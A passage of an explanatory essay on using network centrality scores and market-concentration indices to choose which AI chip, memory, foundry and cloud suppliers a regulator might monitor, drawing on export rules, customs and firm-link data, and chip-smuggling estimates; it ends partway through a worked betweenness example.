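# Network centrality as a tool for choosing which AI hardware and cloud suppliers to watch

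## AI hardware suppliers and three reasons to watch one

Network centrality measures score each member of a network by its position. In a railway network, a junction where six lines meet scores higher than a station at the end of a branch line. Researchers have applied these scores to world trade in minerals and other commodities to look for points where supply could fail. AI chips also depend on a trading network, which runs from the makers of factory equipment to the cloud providers that rent out finished machines. Governments have started to regulate AI through this network, but no regulator has the staff to follow every firm in it closely. Centrality scores might help a regulator draw up a watch list of suppliers to ask for regular information or place duties on.

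Whether network centrality can help choose which suppliers to watch depends first on what the list is for. A supplier may deserve attention because nobody could replace it, because someone could misuse it, or because chips are easy to count at its point in the supply chain. These reasons may lead to different firms.

### How an AI accelerator reaches a data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic behind AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Its supply chain starts with Carl Zeiss SMT, a German optics company that polishes mirrors and sells them to ASML, a Dutch company. ASML builds the mirrors into EUV lithography machines, which only it sells and which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip.

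The pattern comes from a chip designer, usually Nvidia of California, whose engineers work with software from three main firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips designed by others. For the most advanced designs, that is generally TSMC in Taiwan. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked right beside the processor, because the processor would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of this memory. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the separate step that joins processor and memory into one unit, using a technique it calls CoWoS. A server maker, the largest being Foxconn of Taiwan, then mounts the accelerators in racks with power, cooling and networking. Finally, a cloud provider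 fills data centres with these racks and rents out time on them. Upstream firms are those nearer the mirrors, and downstream firms are those nearer the final user.

The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at most of these steps on a single scale. The table gives the shares and scores as of July 2026. Akimitsu does not cover optics or server assembly, and gives a leading share but no score for some steps.

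| Step | Leading firm | Share of the market | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV optics | Carl Zeiss SMT | ASML's sole supplier | – | – |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Design software | Synopsys | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Leading-edge manufacturing | TSMC | 92% (all of Taiwan) | – | – |
| HBM | SK Hynix | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
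| AI accelerators | Nvidia | 86% | – | – |
| Server assembly | Foxconn | – | – | – |
| Cloud | Amazon | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |

The scale is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. Take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. One firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, the maximum. HBM makes a convenient example, because three firms divide the market with nothing left over. If SK Hynix has 57 per cent and its two rivals have 22 and 21, then

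57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174,

which is the score in the table. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here 2.4. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu adds up the squared market shares of only the firms that a source names and leaves out the small remainder, so each score is a minimum. This minimum is often close to the true score. For example, TSMC's 90 per cent share of advanced packaging gives 90² = 8,100, and even if a single rival held the rest, the score would be only 8,200.

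The arithmetic is also correct elsewhere. Cloud shares of 29, 20 and 13 per cent for Amazon, Microsoft and Google give exactly 1,410, and shares of 31, 30 and 13 per cent for the three design-software firms give exactly 2,030. A bigger worry is that the cloud shares measure revenue, which includes every website and payroll system that runs on rented machines and excludes companies that buy accelerators only for their own use. Akimitsu therefore calls cloud revenue a proxy for installed computing capacity.

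The accelerator share rests on analysts' estimates. Akimitsu gives no index and does not name the firm with 86 per cent, though it can only be Nvidia. Squaring that share gives a minimum index of 7,396. But a share of chip sales can leave out accelerators that a company designs for its own data centres, as Google does. If such chips made up a quarter of the world's total and the 86 per cent excluded them, Nvidia's share of all accelerators would be about 65 per cent, and the minimum index would fall to roughly 4,200.

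The 92 per cent for leading-edge manufacturing is the least reliable number in the table. Akimitsu takes it from a 2021 report, and it is Taiwan's share, not TSMC's. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona as well. The other chip and cloud shares are for 2025 and change from quarter to quarter. But a change of a few points would not affect Akimitsu's main finding, which is the order of the scored layers, with modest concentration in the cloud and severe concentration in packaging and lithography.

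That still leaves a regulator some way from a watch list. An HHI belongs to a layer, and a watch list consists of firms.

### Compute governance and its rules in late 2026

Compute governance means regulating and overseeing AI through the chips and data centres that supply its computing power, or compute. Akimitsu takes the case for it from Girish Sastry and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that compute is unusually governable because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can count it, and very few firms produce it.

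The fourth reason matters a great deal. A rule on advanced packaging covers nine tenths of the world's supply if it applies to TSMC. A rule on frontier models has to cover many more parties. Akimitsu reports a concentration index of around 490 for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025, equivalent to some twenty developers of equal size.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how governments could check each other's compliance with treaties limiting AI. They advised governments to track chips rather than hunt for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. A covert data centre may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors would first locate the chips, for instance by watching the fabrication plants, and then keep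 track of them with cameras or with hardware on the chip that reports its location.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of the methods they survey need years of development, and that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location. Concentration helps a regulator find out where chips start, but finding out what a chip is computing two years later is a different and harder problem.

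The newest compute rule in force at the start of December 2026 was an American export control, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November it has required a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's legal alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022 provide. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies, and formally withdraws the AI Diffusion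 Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that was never enforced. Three more export-control measures were pending in Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. Lawmakers had moved in July to add them to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures on 3 December.

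### Failure, capture and oversight

A regulator might watch a supplier because it could **fail**. Fire, earthquake, war or bankruptcy could stop its production, and the regulator wants to know how much compute the world would lose and for how long. For example, leading accelerators need HBM, so if SK Hynix stopped making it, with no stocks to draw on and no spare capacity at Samsung or Micron, the output of those accelerators would fall by about 57 per cent.

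The other reasons to watch a supplier apply much less to SK Hynix. It sells to a few chip companies and knows little about who eventually uses the accelerators. Someone who took control of it could cut off a chip designer's memory supply, but could not easily cut off one AI developer while supplying another.

That kind of choice makes **capture** dangerous. Capture means that a supplier comes under the control of a party that can use it against the regulator's aims, whether a foreign government, a new owner or the firm's own management. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, writes that the owner of a global cloud platform can already reserve scarce processors, give credits to developers and build its own models into established software in the ordinary course of business, all while competing with its own customers.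 Marciniak adds that smaller models, openly released models and rented capacity reduce this power without ending it.

Amazon shows how much the effects of capturing a supplier can differ from the effects of its failure. Its cloud is the largest, but it has less than a third of the least concentrated market in the table. If it failed, customers could move to Microsoft or Google, though with considerable difficulty and only as far as those two had spare capacity. Someone who captured it could decide, customer by customer, who gets to train a model in a given month. Total supply would not change, so a regulator that looked only for shortages would miss the capture.

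The case for **oversight** is different in kind, because the supplier need not pose any danger. Regulators can use some firms' positions in the supply chain to see chips or stop them. Nvidia sells most accelerators, deals with the first buyers and writes much of the software that runs on the chips. The Chip Security Act would make use of that position. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have, within a year of enactment, a security mechanism "that enables reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Either periodic audits or signals that establish a chip's location would satisfy the bill. Rehman, who claims no legal training, objects that periodic audits give an owner time to move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive.

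Accounts differ on how well Nvidia can track its chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the mandates were feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But in December 2025 the company announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data-centre locations, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

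Nvidia's failure would also matter, but perhaps less than its market share suggests. If the company went bankrupt, its designs would survive, and TSMC could keep making the chips for whoever bought the rights. A memory factory damaged by fire, however, could not resume production just by changing owners.

TSMC, however, ranks high for all three reasons. It both makes and packages the processors, so its failure would stop more production than SK Hynix's. Whoever controlled it could choose which chip designers to supply. The November rule also already uses it for oversight. Under the rule, a foundry or packager that handles an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise by one of a few routes, some of which are closed to designers from countries that need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that this gives the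 government "critical oversight" of companies that use chip factories in third countries.

A regulator can identify TSMC without network analysis but needs help with less obvious firms, to which only one of the three reasons applies. A single score that ranks SK Hynix, Amazon and Nvidia together will reflect at most one of those reasons.

### Suppliers as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines between them. In a supplier graph each point, or *node*, is a firm or a country, and each line, or *edge*, is a supply relationship. Edges have a *direction*, from supplier to buyer. The accelerator's journey, much simplified, is a path along six nodes:

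Carl Zeiss SMT → ASML → TSMC → Nvidia → Foxconn → Amazon.

An edge can also have a *weight*, a number such as the dollars the buyer pays the supplier in a year, the units shipped, or the share of the buyer's input that the supplier provides.

Each of these choices affects the result. Akimitsu's figures for frontier models show how much can depend on the nodes. The index stays near 500 when the participants are organisations, but it was about 5,539 in 2026, on part-year data, when the participants were countries, because nearly all of those organisations are American or Chinese. A regulator worried about one company's management would draw a different graph of the industry from one worried about a single government.

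Weights can mislead in another way. Gallium is a metal that some chips need, and China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary supply. It accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost. Akimitsu uses a standard result here: if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. Take θ to be one thousandth, for illustration. If the price of gallium doubled and the chipmaker used as much as before, the chip would cost 0.1 per cent more. In a graph with dollar weights, the edge from the gallium refiner to the chipmaker would be almost too thin to see. Yet if the gallium did not arrive, the chipmaker could not make the chip at any price. (A lithography machine is different again, since it keeps working for a time after its maker has stopped.)

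This effort is worthwhile because market shares don't show who buys from whom. Imagine two foundries, F1 and F2, that each make half of the world's accelerators, and two packagers, P1 and P2, that each package half. Both layers have an HHI of 5,000. A chemicals company supplies F1 and P1, and neither can work without it. Now suppose the chemicals company fails.

- If P1 packages the chips from F1, half of world output stops. The other half runs from F2 to P2 and never touches the chemicals company.
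- If P1 packages the chips from F2, everything stops. F1 makes no chips, and F2 makes chips that nobody can package, at least until P2, which now stands idle, learns to handle them.

Each firm has the same market share in both cases, so every HHI is the same. The cases differ only in their edges, yet the damage is twice as large in one as in the other.

Dependence of this kind is easy to overlook in real supply chains. Amazon's newest accelerators depend on mirrors from Carl Zeiss SMT, but Amazon does not buy the mirrors itself, so its accounts would not show the dependence. Akimitsu cites work by Richard Baldwin and Rebecca Freeman on the same problem in international trade, where measures of exposure to foreign shocks are too low because they miss links further upstream.

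A graph should improve most on a list of market shares among the makers of chemicals, components and networking equipment, where several firms share each market and the damage from losing one depends on which customers it has. Those are also the firms whose customers outsiders know least about. The advantage should be smallest at steps like EUV lithography, where all production depends on one seller however the graph's edges are drawn.

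## Data for a supplier graph, and what each source leaves out

There is no complete public record of who supplies whom in AI hardware, so anyone building a supplier graph has to piece it together from customs statistics, company disclosures, web pages and estimates. They first have to decide what the nodes, edges and weights represent, because those choices determine what a high centrality score means.

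### Choosing nodes, edges and weights

Whether a node should be a plant, a firm or a country depends on the event a regulator fears. An earthquake stops a plant, a hostile takeover changes a whole firm wherever its plants are, and an export ban covers everything inside a country's borders, including foreign-owned factories. If TSMC is a single node, the graph combines its Arizona factory with its factories in Taiwan, and the firm's score will overstate what an earthquake in Taiwan could destroy.

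Countries are hard to define as nodes because a company may have its headquarters in one country and operate in another. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country can occupy. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine of them, but activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. Vietnam holds one position through its own firms and four through activity on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Switzerland therefore ranks above Vietnam in a graph of headquarters but below it in a graph of factories. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of connection proves that the government controls anything.

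An edge can stand for goods, a licence, a service or an investment, and losing each has different effects. If a gas supplier stops delivering to a foundry, production ends when the tanks run out. If Synopsys withdraws Nvidia's software licence, the foundry can keep making today's chips, but the next design is at risk. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) mentions Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a major customer, to finance purchases of Nvidia's own processors. Adding that investment to a graph of goods could raise a firm's score before any more chips were delivered. Köse and colleagues label supply, partnership and ownership links separately, and supply links make up less than half of the relationships they found.

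Dollar values are the easiest edge weights to find, but they can badly misrepresent AI chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an analyst estimate that Amazon's Trainium2 accelerator costs the company roughly $4,000 per chip. Nvidia's H100 sells for more than $20,000, and about one and a half Trainium2 chips match its computing power. The same amount of compute therefore costs about $6,000 with Trainium2 and more than $20,000 with the H100, so a dollar-weighted edge would have more than three times the weight for Nvidia.

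Counting chips avoids the price problem but misses changes in their speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks computing power, reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's accelerators in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster. Epoch AI therefore converts most of its counts into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would perform as many 8-bit operations per second.

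A third option is the share of a buyer's input that a supplier provides, which depends heavily on how "input" is defined. Suppose a foundry spends $1 billion a year, including $1 million on a special gas that only one firm sells. The gas supplier's weight is 0.1 per cent if input means all the foundry's purchases, but 100 per cent if it means only purchases of that gas. The first definition repeats the gallium problem. The second avoids it, but also gives 100 per cent to the only firm that caters the foundry's canteen, so someone who knows chipmaking still has to mark which inputs are essential.

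### Customs records

Customs officers classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of product codes whose first six digits mean the same thing in every country. The UN Comtrade database collects the trade figures that countries report under these codes. Most flows appear in it twice, once as the seller's exports and once as the buyer's imports, and the two figures often differ. BACI, a database from the French research centre CEPII, reconciles them into one figure for each product, year and pair of countries. Researchers who study trade networks like BACI because it is free, covers nearly the whole world and needs little cleaning.

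Customs codes do not separate AI accelerators from other chips and servers. The six-digit code for processors, 8542.31, covers AI chips and all others. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two codes for servers and similar machines (8471.50 and 8471.80) and one for computer parts, including graphics cards (8473.30). World trade under these three codes came to more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65 per cent more than a year earlier. According to the paper, this total includes products unrelated to AI and omits some AI hardware.

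Longer national codes don't solve this problem. The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processors, which include Nvidia's accelerators, but the imports recorded under it are far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest, probably because the processors arrive inside graphics cards and servers, which have other codes. Countries also classify the same machines differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes combined, but American officials put most of it under 8471.50 and Taiwanese officials put more under each of the other two. Adding the codes together removes the disagreement, but the total doesn't distinguish servers from parts.

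BACI has no row for Taiwan and places its trade in "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), code 490, according to World Trade Atlas (2026), a website that presents BACI data. In 2024 that row had the largest share of world integrated circuit exports, at 23.9 per cent. Analysts commonly read it as Taiwan, which is reasonable for chips. A researcher who drops every row without a country name will therefore remove Taiwan, where TSMC is based, from the data.

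Re-exports also distort the flows. If a server is assembled in Mexico from Taiwanese parts and then shipped to a data centre in Texas, the trade data count the value of its processors on two edges, Taiwan to Mexico and Mexico to the United States. Mexico's total trade therefore includes the full price of chips that workers there only installed in servers. It can also be unclear whether a country is a stop on the way or the destination. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent in a year, and Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, could not tell whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing the machines on.

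Customs data may barely show the firms that matter most to AI. Nvidia's accelerators are made in Taiwan, so a shipment to a Malaysian data centre is recorded as a Taiwanese export, and the statistics credit Taiwan with the value of Nvidia's design, which accounts for much of the price. Synopsys's software licences don't pass through customs, and payments for them appear in services statistics. A country ranking based on customs data will therefore give the United States too little weight in chip design, where it is strongest.

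Published work gives some reason for caution about such rankings. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) combines network analysis with machine learning to find which countries would be hardest to replace as exporters of raw materials for microelectronics. It identifies the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan, but acknowledges that its method gives China too little importance. It also notes that trade data reflect past investment, and that buyers may stay with a supplier out of habit even when they could easily switch.

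Customs data can still help when combined with knowledge of the chips themselves. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. These shares are useful for weighting countries in a supplier graph, but they don't show which firm depends on which.

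### Records of links between firms

Tax offices hold the best records of supplier links. Where a country requires firms to report their sales to each business customer for value-added tax, the records form a nearly complete map of domestic trade, with an amount of money on every edge. Köse and colleagues mention research that used these records in Ecuador, Belgium and Hungary. The records are confidential and hard for researchers to access. They also leave out cross-border sales, and none of the three countries is home to a firm on the path from Carl Zeiss SMT to Amazon.

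Commercial databases such as FactSet and S&P Capital IQ include supplier links between firms in different countries. Their staff collect these links from company disclosures, so the databases cover mostly large, publicly traded firms. Köse and colleagues call the databases "prohibitively expensive".

Databases built from company disclosures are likely to miss the suppliers of private firms. Two of ASML's German suppliers, Carl Zeiss SMT and Trumpf, which makes the lasers for the EUV machines, are not listed on a stock exchange. A database can still record their links to ASML, because ASML is listed and describes its key suppliers in its annual reports. But it is likely to miss the firms that sell Zeiss its glass or Trumpf its laser parts, because in those cases the buyer is private too. Those firms may be just as hard to replace, and without them the graph would show Zeiss and Trumpf as having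 no suppliers. This gap matters because a graph should help most with obscure firms.

The newest method is to extract links from text. Earlier researchers used news stories, which favour famous companies. Köse and colleagues used firms' own websites. They started with more than 21,000 semiconductor-related firms, retrieved their pages for 2015 to 2025 from a public web archive, and used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to pick out statements about suppliers, partners and owners. This is much cheaper than subscribing to a commercial database, though their starting list came from one, Orbis. They found links for only about 1,300 firms. The other 94 per cent either have no website in the archive or do not name their business partners there.

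On pages that humans had labelled, the model found 70 per cent of those that described a business relationship, and 88 per cent of the pages it flagged did describe one. These errors are a smaller problem than secrecy, because a supplier that keeps its customers secret will be missing however accurate the model is.

A comparison with S&P Capital IQ gives a feel for how much is missing. Among the firms that appear in both sources, S&P has 3,031 supply links and the websites yielded 1,692, but only 380 links are in both. Köse and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that their method adds new information, which is fair. It is also rather worrying. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many of a second catch carry a mark. The same reasoning works here. S&P contains 380 of the 1,692 website links, or 22 per cent. If it contains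 the same proportion of all links among these firms, the true total is

3,031 × 1,692 ÷ 380 ≈ 13,500,

and the two sources together, with 4,343 different links, cover about a third of it.

This is a rough figure. Both sources probably favour links that firms are happy to publicise, which would make the true total larger. Links the language model misread, or firms the researchers failed to match, would make it smaller. Still, only large errors would make the combined coverage look good. The gaps are also uneven. Arm, which licenses chip designs, has more customers in the website data, while Samsung has more in S&P, so a count of customers could favour either company depending on the source.

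Websites also rarely give order sizes, so most of these edges have no weight. Researchers can estimate missing links statistically from aggregate data, but Köse and colleagues consider the estimates for particular pairs of firms too unreliable to guide policy.

### What Epoch AI's chip data can supply

For AI chips in particular, Epoch AI publishes free estimates that could fill in many of the missing weights. Its sales data cover accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and You and colleagues explain how they estimate each one. Nvidia has disclosed the most about its sales. For AMD they divide revenue by price. AMD said that its AI accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and its main model that year, the MI300X, cost somewhere between $10,000 and $15,000. If AMD had sold nothing else, $5 billion would mean between 333,000 and 500,000 chips. (The real calculation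 splits the revenue among several models and runs thousands of random draws.)

Other designers' chips are harder to count. Google buys its accelerators through Broadcom, so You and colleagues start from Broadcom's remarks to investors. For Amazon, they start from two data centres, in Indiana and Mississippi, that it built with the AI developer Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggest that the two hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. You and colleagues judge this to be around half of the Trainium2 chips in use, so they estimate a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. The Huawei estimate is the most uncertain. For the company's 2025 output, they had estimates of about 805,000 chips from one analyst and 700,000 from another, and a figure of 200,000 from the US Commerce Department, which may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

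Further upstream, Epoch AI estimates how many advanced wafers, how much CoWoS packaging and how many dollars' worth of HBM each leading designer used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. These estimates are close to ideal weights for the edges from TSMC to its customers, and they correspond to limits on production. They don't cover the chemicals, optics and factory equipment needed to make those three components.

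The edges from cloud providers to AI developers are generally the least visible part of the graph, and they matter most if someone captures a cloud provider. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to estimate how many chips the largest American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers own. It does not track who uses them, and most leading AI developers train their models on chips that belong to someone else. Maps of data centres have the same limitation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) places about three quarters of the computing power of AI supercomputers in the United States, but notes that customers elsewhere can rent many of these machines remotely. The Indiana and Mississippi sites are an exception, because both the owner and the main user are public.

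The estimates can also contain ordinary mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its treatment of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent.

### Smuggled chips as missing edges

All these sources miss links that people deliberately hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best estimate of the scale of this hidden trade, with 660,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

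Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the smuggling route. At the export end, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of this total. Prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sold servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's checks found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, which gave an estimate of roughly 530,000.

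At the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers in banned chips by the number each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. That gave about 700,000 chips. The final figure combines this estimate with the one from the export end, which gets more weight.

The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, a range that changes the implied total by a factor of eight. The similarity of other estimates offers little reassurance, because the estimates build on one another. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had already used the dealer method and estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI then drew on ChinaTalk's work for the Chinese part of its own estimate.

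Customs data provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. False declarations by exporters would explain the gap. Chinese buyers have less reason to lie, since selling these chips is legal in China. In June 2026 Malaysian officials seized 72 servers containing AI chips that the exporter had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case in October.

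The raw Comtrade reports are worth keeping alongside BACI. BACI reconciles the exporter's and importer's figures into a single value, which removes the discrepancy that is the evidence of smuggling.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in this way. The testimony confirms that the supplier graph has hidden edges, which few people still doubted, but not how many chips move along them. McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that senators asked repeatedly how many chips had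 gone to Megaspeed and got evasive answers. Better numbers may follow, because the committee's chairman said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The hearing revealed more about the shape of the graph. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire says that chips kept reaching it from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Huang testified that he had not known of any diversion by Megaspeed and could not answer for the firms his customers sold to. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling". So even Nvidia's complete sales records would show a regulator only the first edge of each route, from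 Nvidia to its direct customer.

How much the missing edges matter depends on the purpose of the list. They matter little for studying supply disruptions, because if TSMC stopped production, the world would lose the same number of chips whether or not some of them had been bound for smugglers. For oversight, they could change the ranking completely. A reseller that secretly passes on its chips looks like a final user, with suppliers but no customers, so any score based on a firm's position between others will be zero.

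### The sources side by side

| Source | Coverage | Weights | Delay | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Comtrade and BACI | Trade in goods between nearly all countries | Dollars and physical quantities | Months for Comtrade; 18 months or more for BACI | Firms, licences, AI chips as a separate product, false declarations |
| Tax records | Nearly all domestic sales between firms in one country | Money | Depends on the tax office | Foreign links; outsiders rarely get access |
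| Commercial databases | Disclosed links, mostly of large listed firms | Often none | Slow updates | Private component makers and their suppliers |
| Website text (Köse and colleagues) | About 1,300 semiconductor firms | None for most links | Yearly snapshots; some links may be old | Links that firms do not advertise |
| Chip sales (You and colleagues) | Five main accelerator designers | Chips, computing power, dollars | Weeks to months | Smaller designers; Huawei's true output |
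| Chip components (Epoch AI) | Wafers, packaging and HBM, by designer | Wafers; dollars for HBM | Quarterly figures, 2024 to 2025 | Chemicals, optics, factory equipment |
| Chip ownership (Epoch AI) | Large cloud companies, xAI, Chinese customers | Computing power | Months | Who uses the chips |
| Smuggling estimates (Epoch AI) | Total flow into China, 2024 to 2025 | Computing power, with a fivefold range | Four months | Most routes and buyers; chips rented from abroad |

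## Measures of position, computed on a ten-firm example

A regulator with a complete supplier graph would still need a formula to rank the firms, and the choice of formula can change the ranking as much as gaps in the data can. *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) catalogues more than 300 formulas. Most are variations on a few ideas, and a graph of ten invented firms is enough to show how much the resulting rankings differ.

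The ten firms are an optics maker, a lithography maker, a foundry, two memory makers, two chip designers and three clouds. They trade as follows:

- Optics maker → lithography maker → foundry
- Foundry → designer 1 and designer 2
- Memory maker 1 → designer 1 and designer 2
- Memory maker 2 → designer 1
- Designer 1 → cloud 1, cloud 2 and cloud 3
- Designer 2 → cloud 3

The roles follow the real supply chain from Carl Zeiss SMT to Amazon, but leave out packaging and server assembly. The example has only one foundry, so no other firm could take over its work. The two memory makers sell the same product. All eleven edges have equal weight, and no goods flow in a circle.

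### Counting buyers and suppliers

The simplest score is *degree*, the number of a firm's edges. Let a(i, j) be 1 if firm i supplies firm j, and 0 if it does not. Then

out-degree of i = Σ a(i, j), summed over all j,

which is the number of firms that i sells to. Swapping i and j inside the brackets gives the in-degree, the number of firms that i buys from. Designer 1 has three buyers and three suppliers, so its total degree is 6, twice that of any other firm.

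Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, sorted the early centrality measures into families that researchers still use. He was writing about people passing messages in small groups, and took degree as an index of how active someone could be in the conversation. For a supplier, the nearest equivalent is the number of customers that its failure would hit directly. Degree ignores firms further away, so the optics maker has a total degree of 1, the same as cloud 1, although every chip in the graph depends on its mirrors.

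*Strength* replaces the count with a sum of edge weights. If w(i, j) is the weight of the edge from i to j,

out-strength of i = Σ w(i, j), summed over all j.

Strength weighted by dollars has the gallium problem, since a cheap but essential input hardly registers. Weighting each link by the supplier's share of the buyer's input works better. Suppose each buyer in the example divides its purchases equally among its suppliers. Clouds 1 and 2 buy everything from designer 1, and cloud 3 buys half, so designer 1 has an out-strength of 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5. The optics maker and the lithography maker each get 1. The foundry gets a third from designer 1 and a half from designer 2, which makes 0.83. Strength describes direct dependence reasonably well, but it leaves out all three clouds' dependence on the foundry, because the foundry is two steps away from them.

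### Lying on the shortest path

*Betweenness* takes in the whole graph. For every pair of firms, find the shortest path from one to the other and give a point to each firm along the way. If several paths are equally short, they share the point. In symbols,

betweenness of k = Σ g(i, j, k) ÷ g(i, j),

where g(i, j) is the number of shortest paths from i to j, g(i, j, k) is the number of those that pass through k, and the sum covers every connected pair that does not include k itself. Freeman wrote the formula for graphs without directions. White and Borgatti (1994), in *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs*, extended it to edges that run one way.

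The sums for the ten firms are short.

- The lithography maker lies between the optics maker and six firms further downstream, so it scores 6.
- The foundry lies between two firms above it and five below, so it scores 2 × 5 = 10.
- Designer 1 is the only route to clouds 1 and 2 for the five firms above it, which gives 5 × 2 = 10. Four of those five can reach cloud 3 equally well through designer 2, which adds four halves, and memory maker 2 can reach it only through designer 1, which adds one more. The total is 13.
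- Designer 2 gets the other four halves, so it scores 2.

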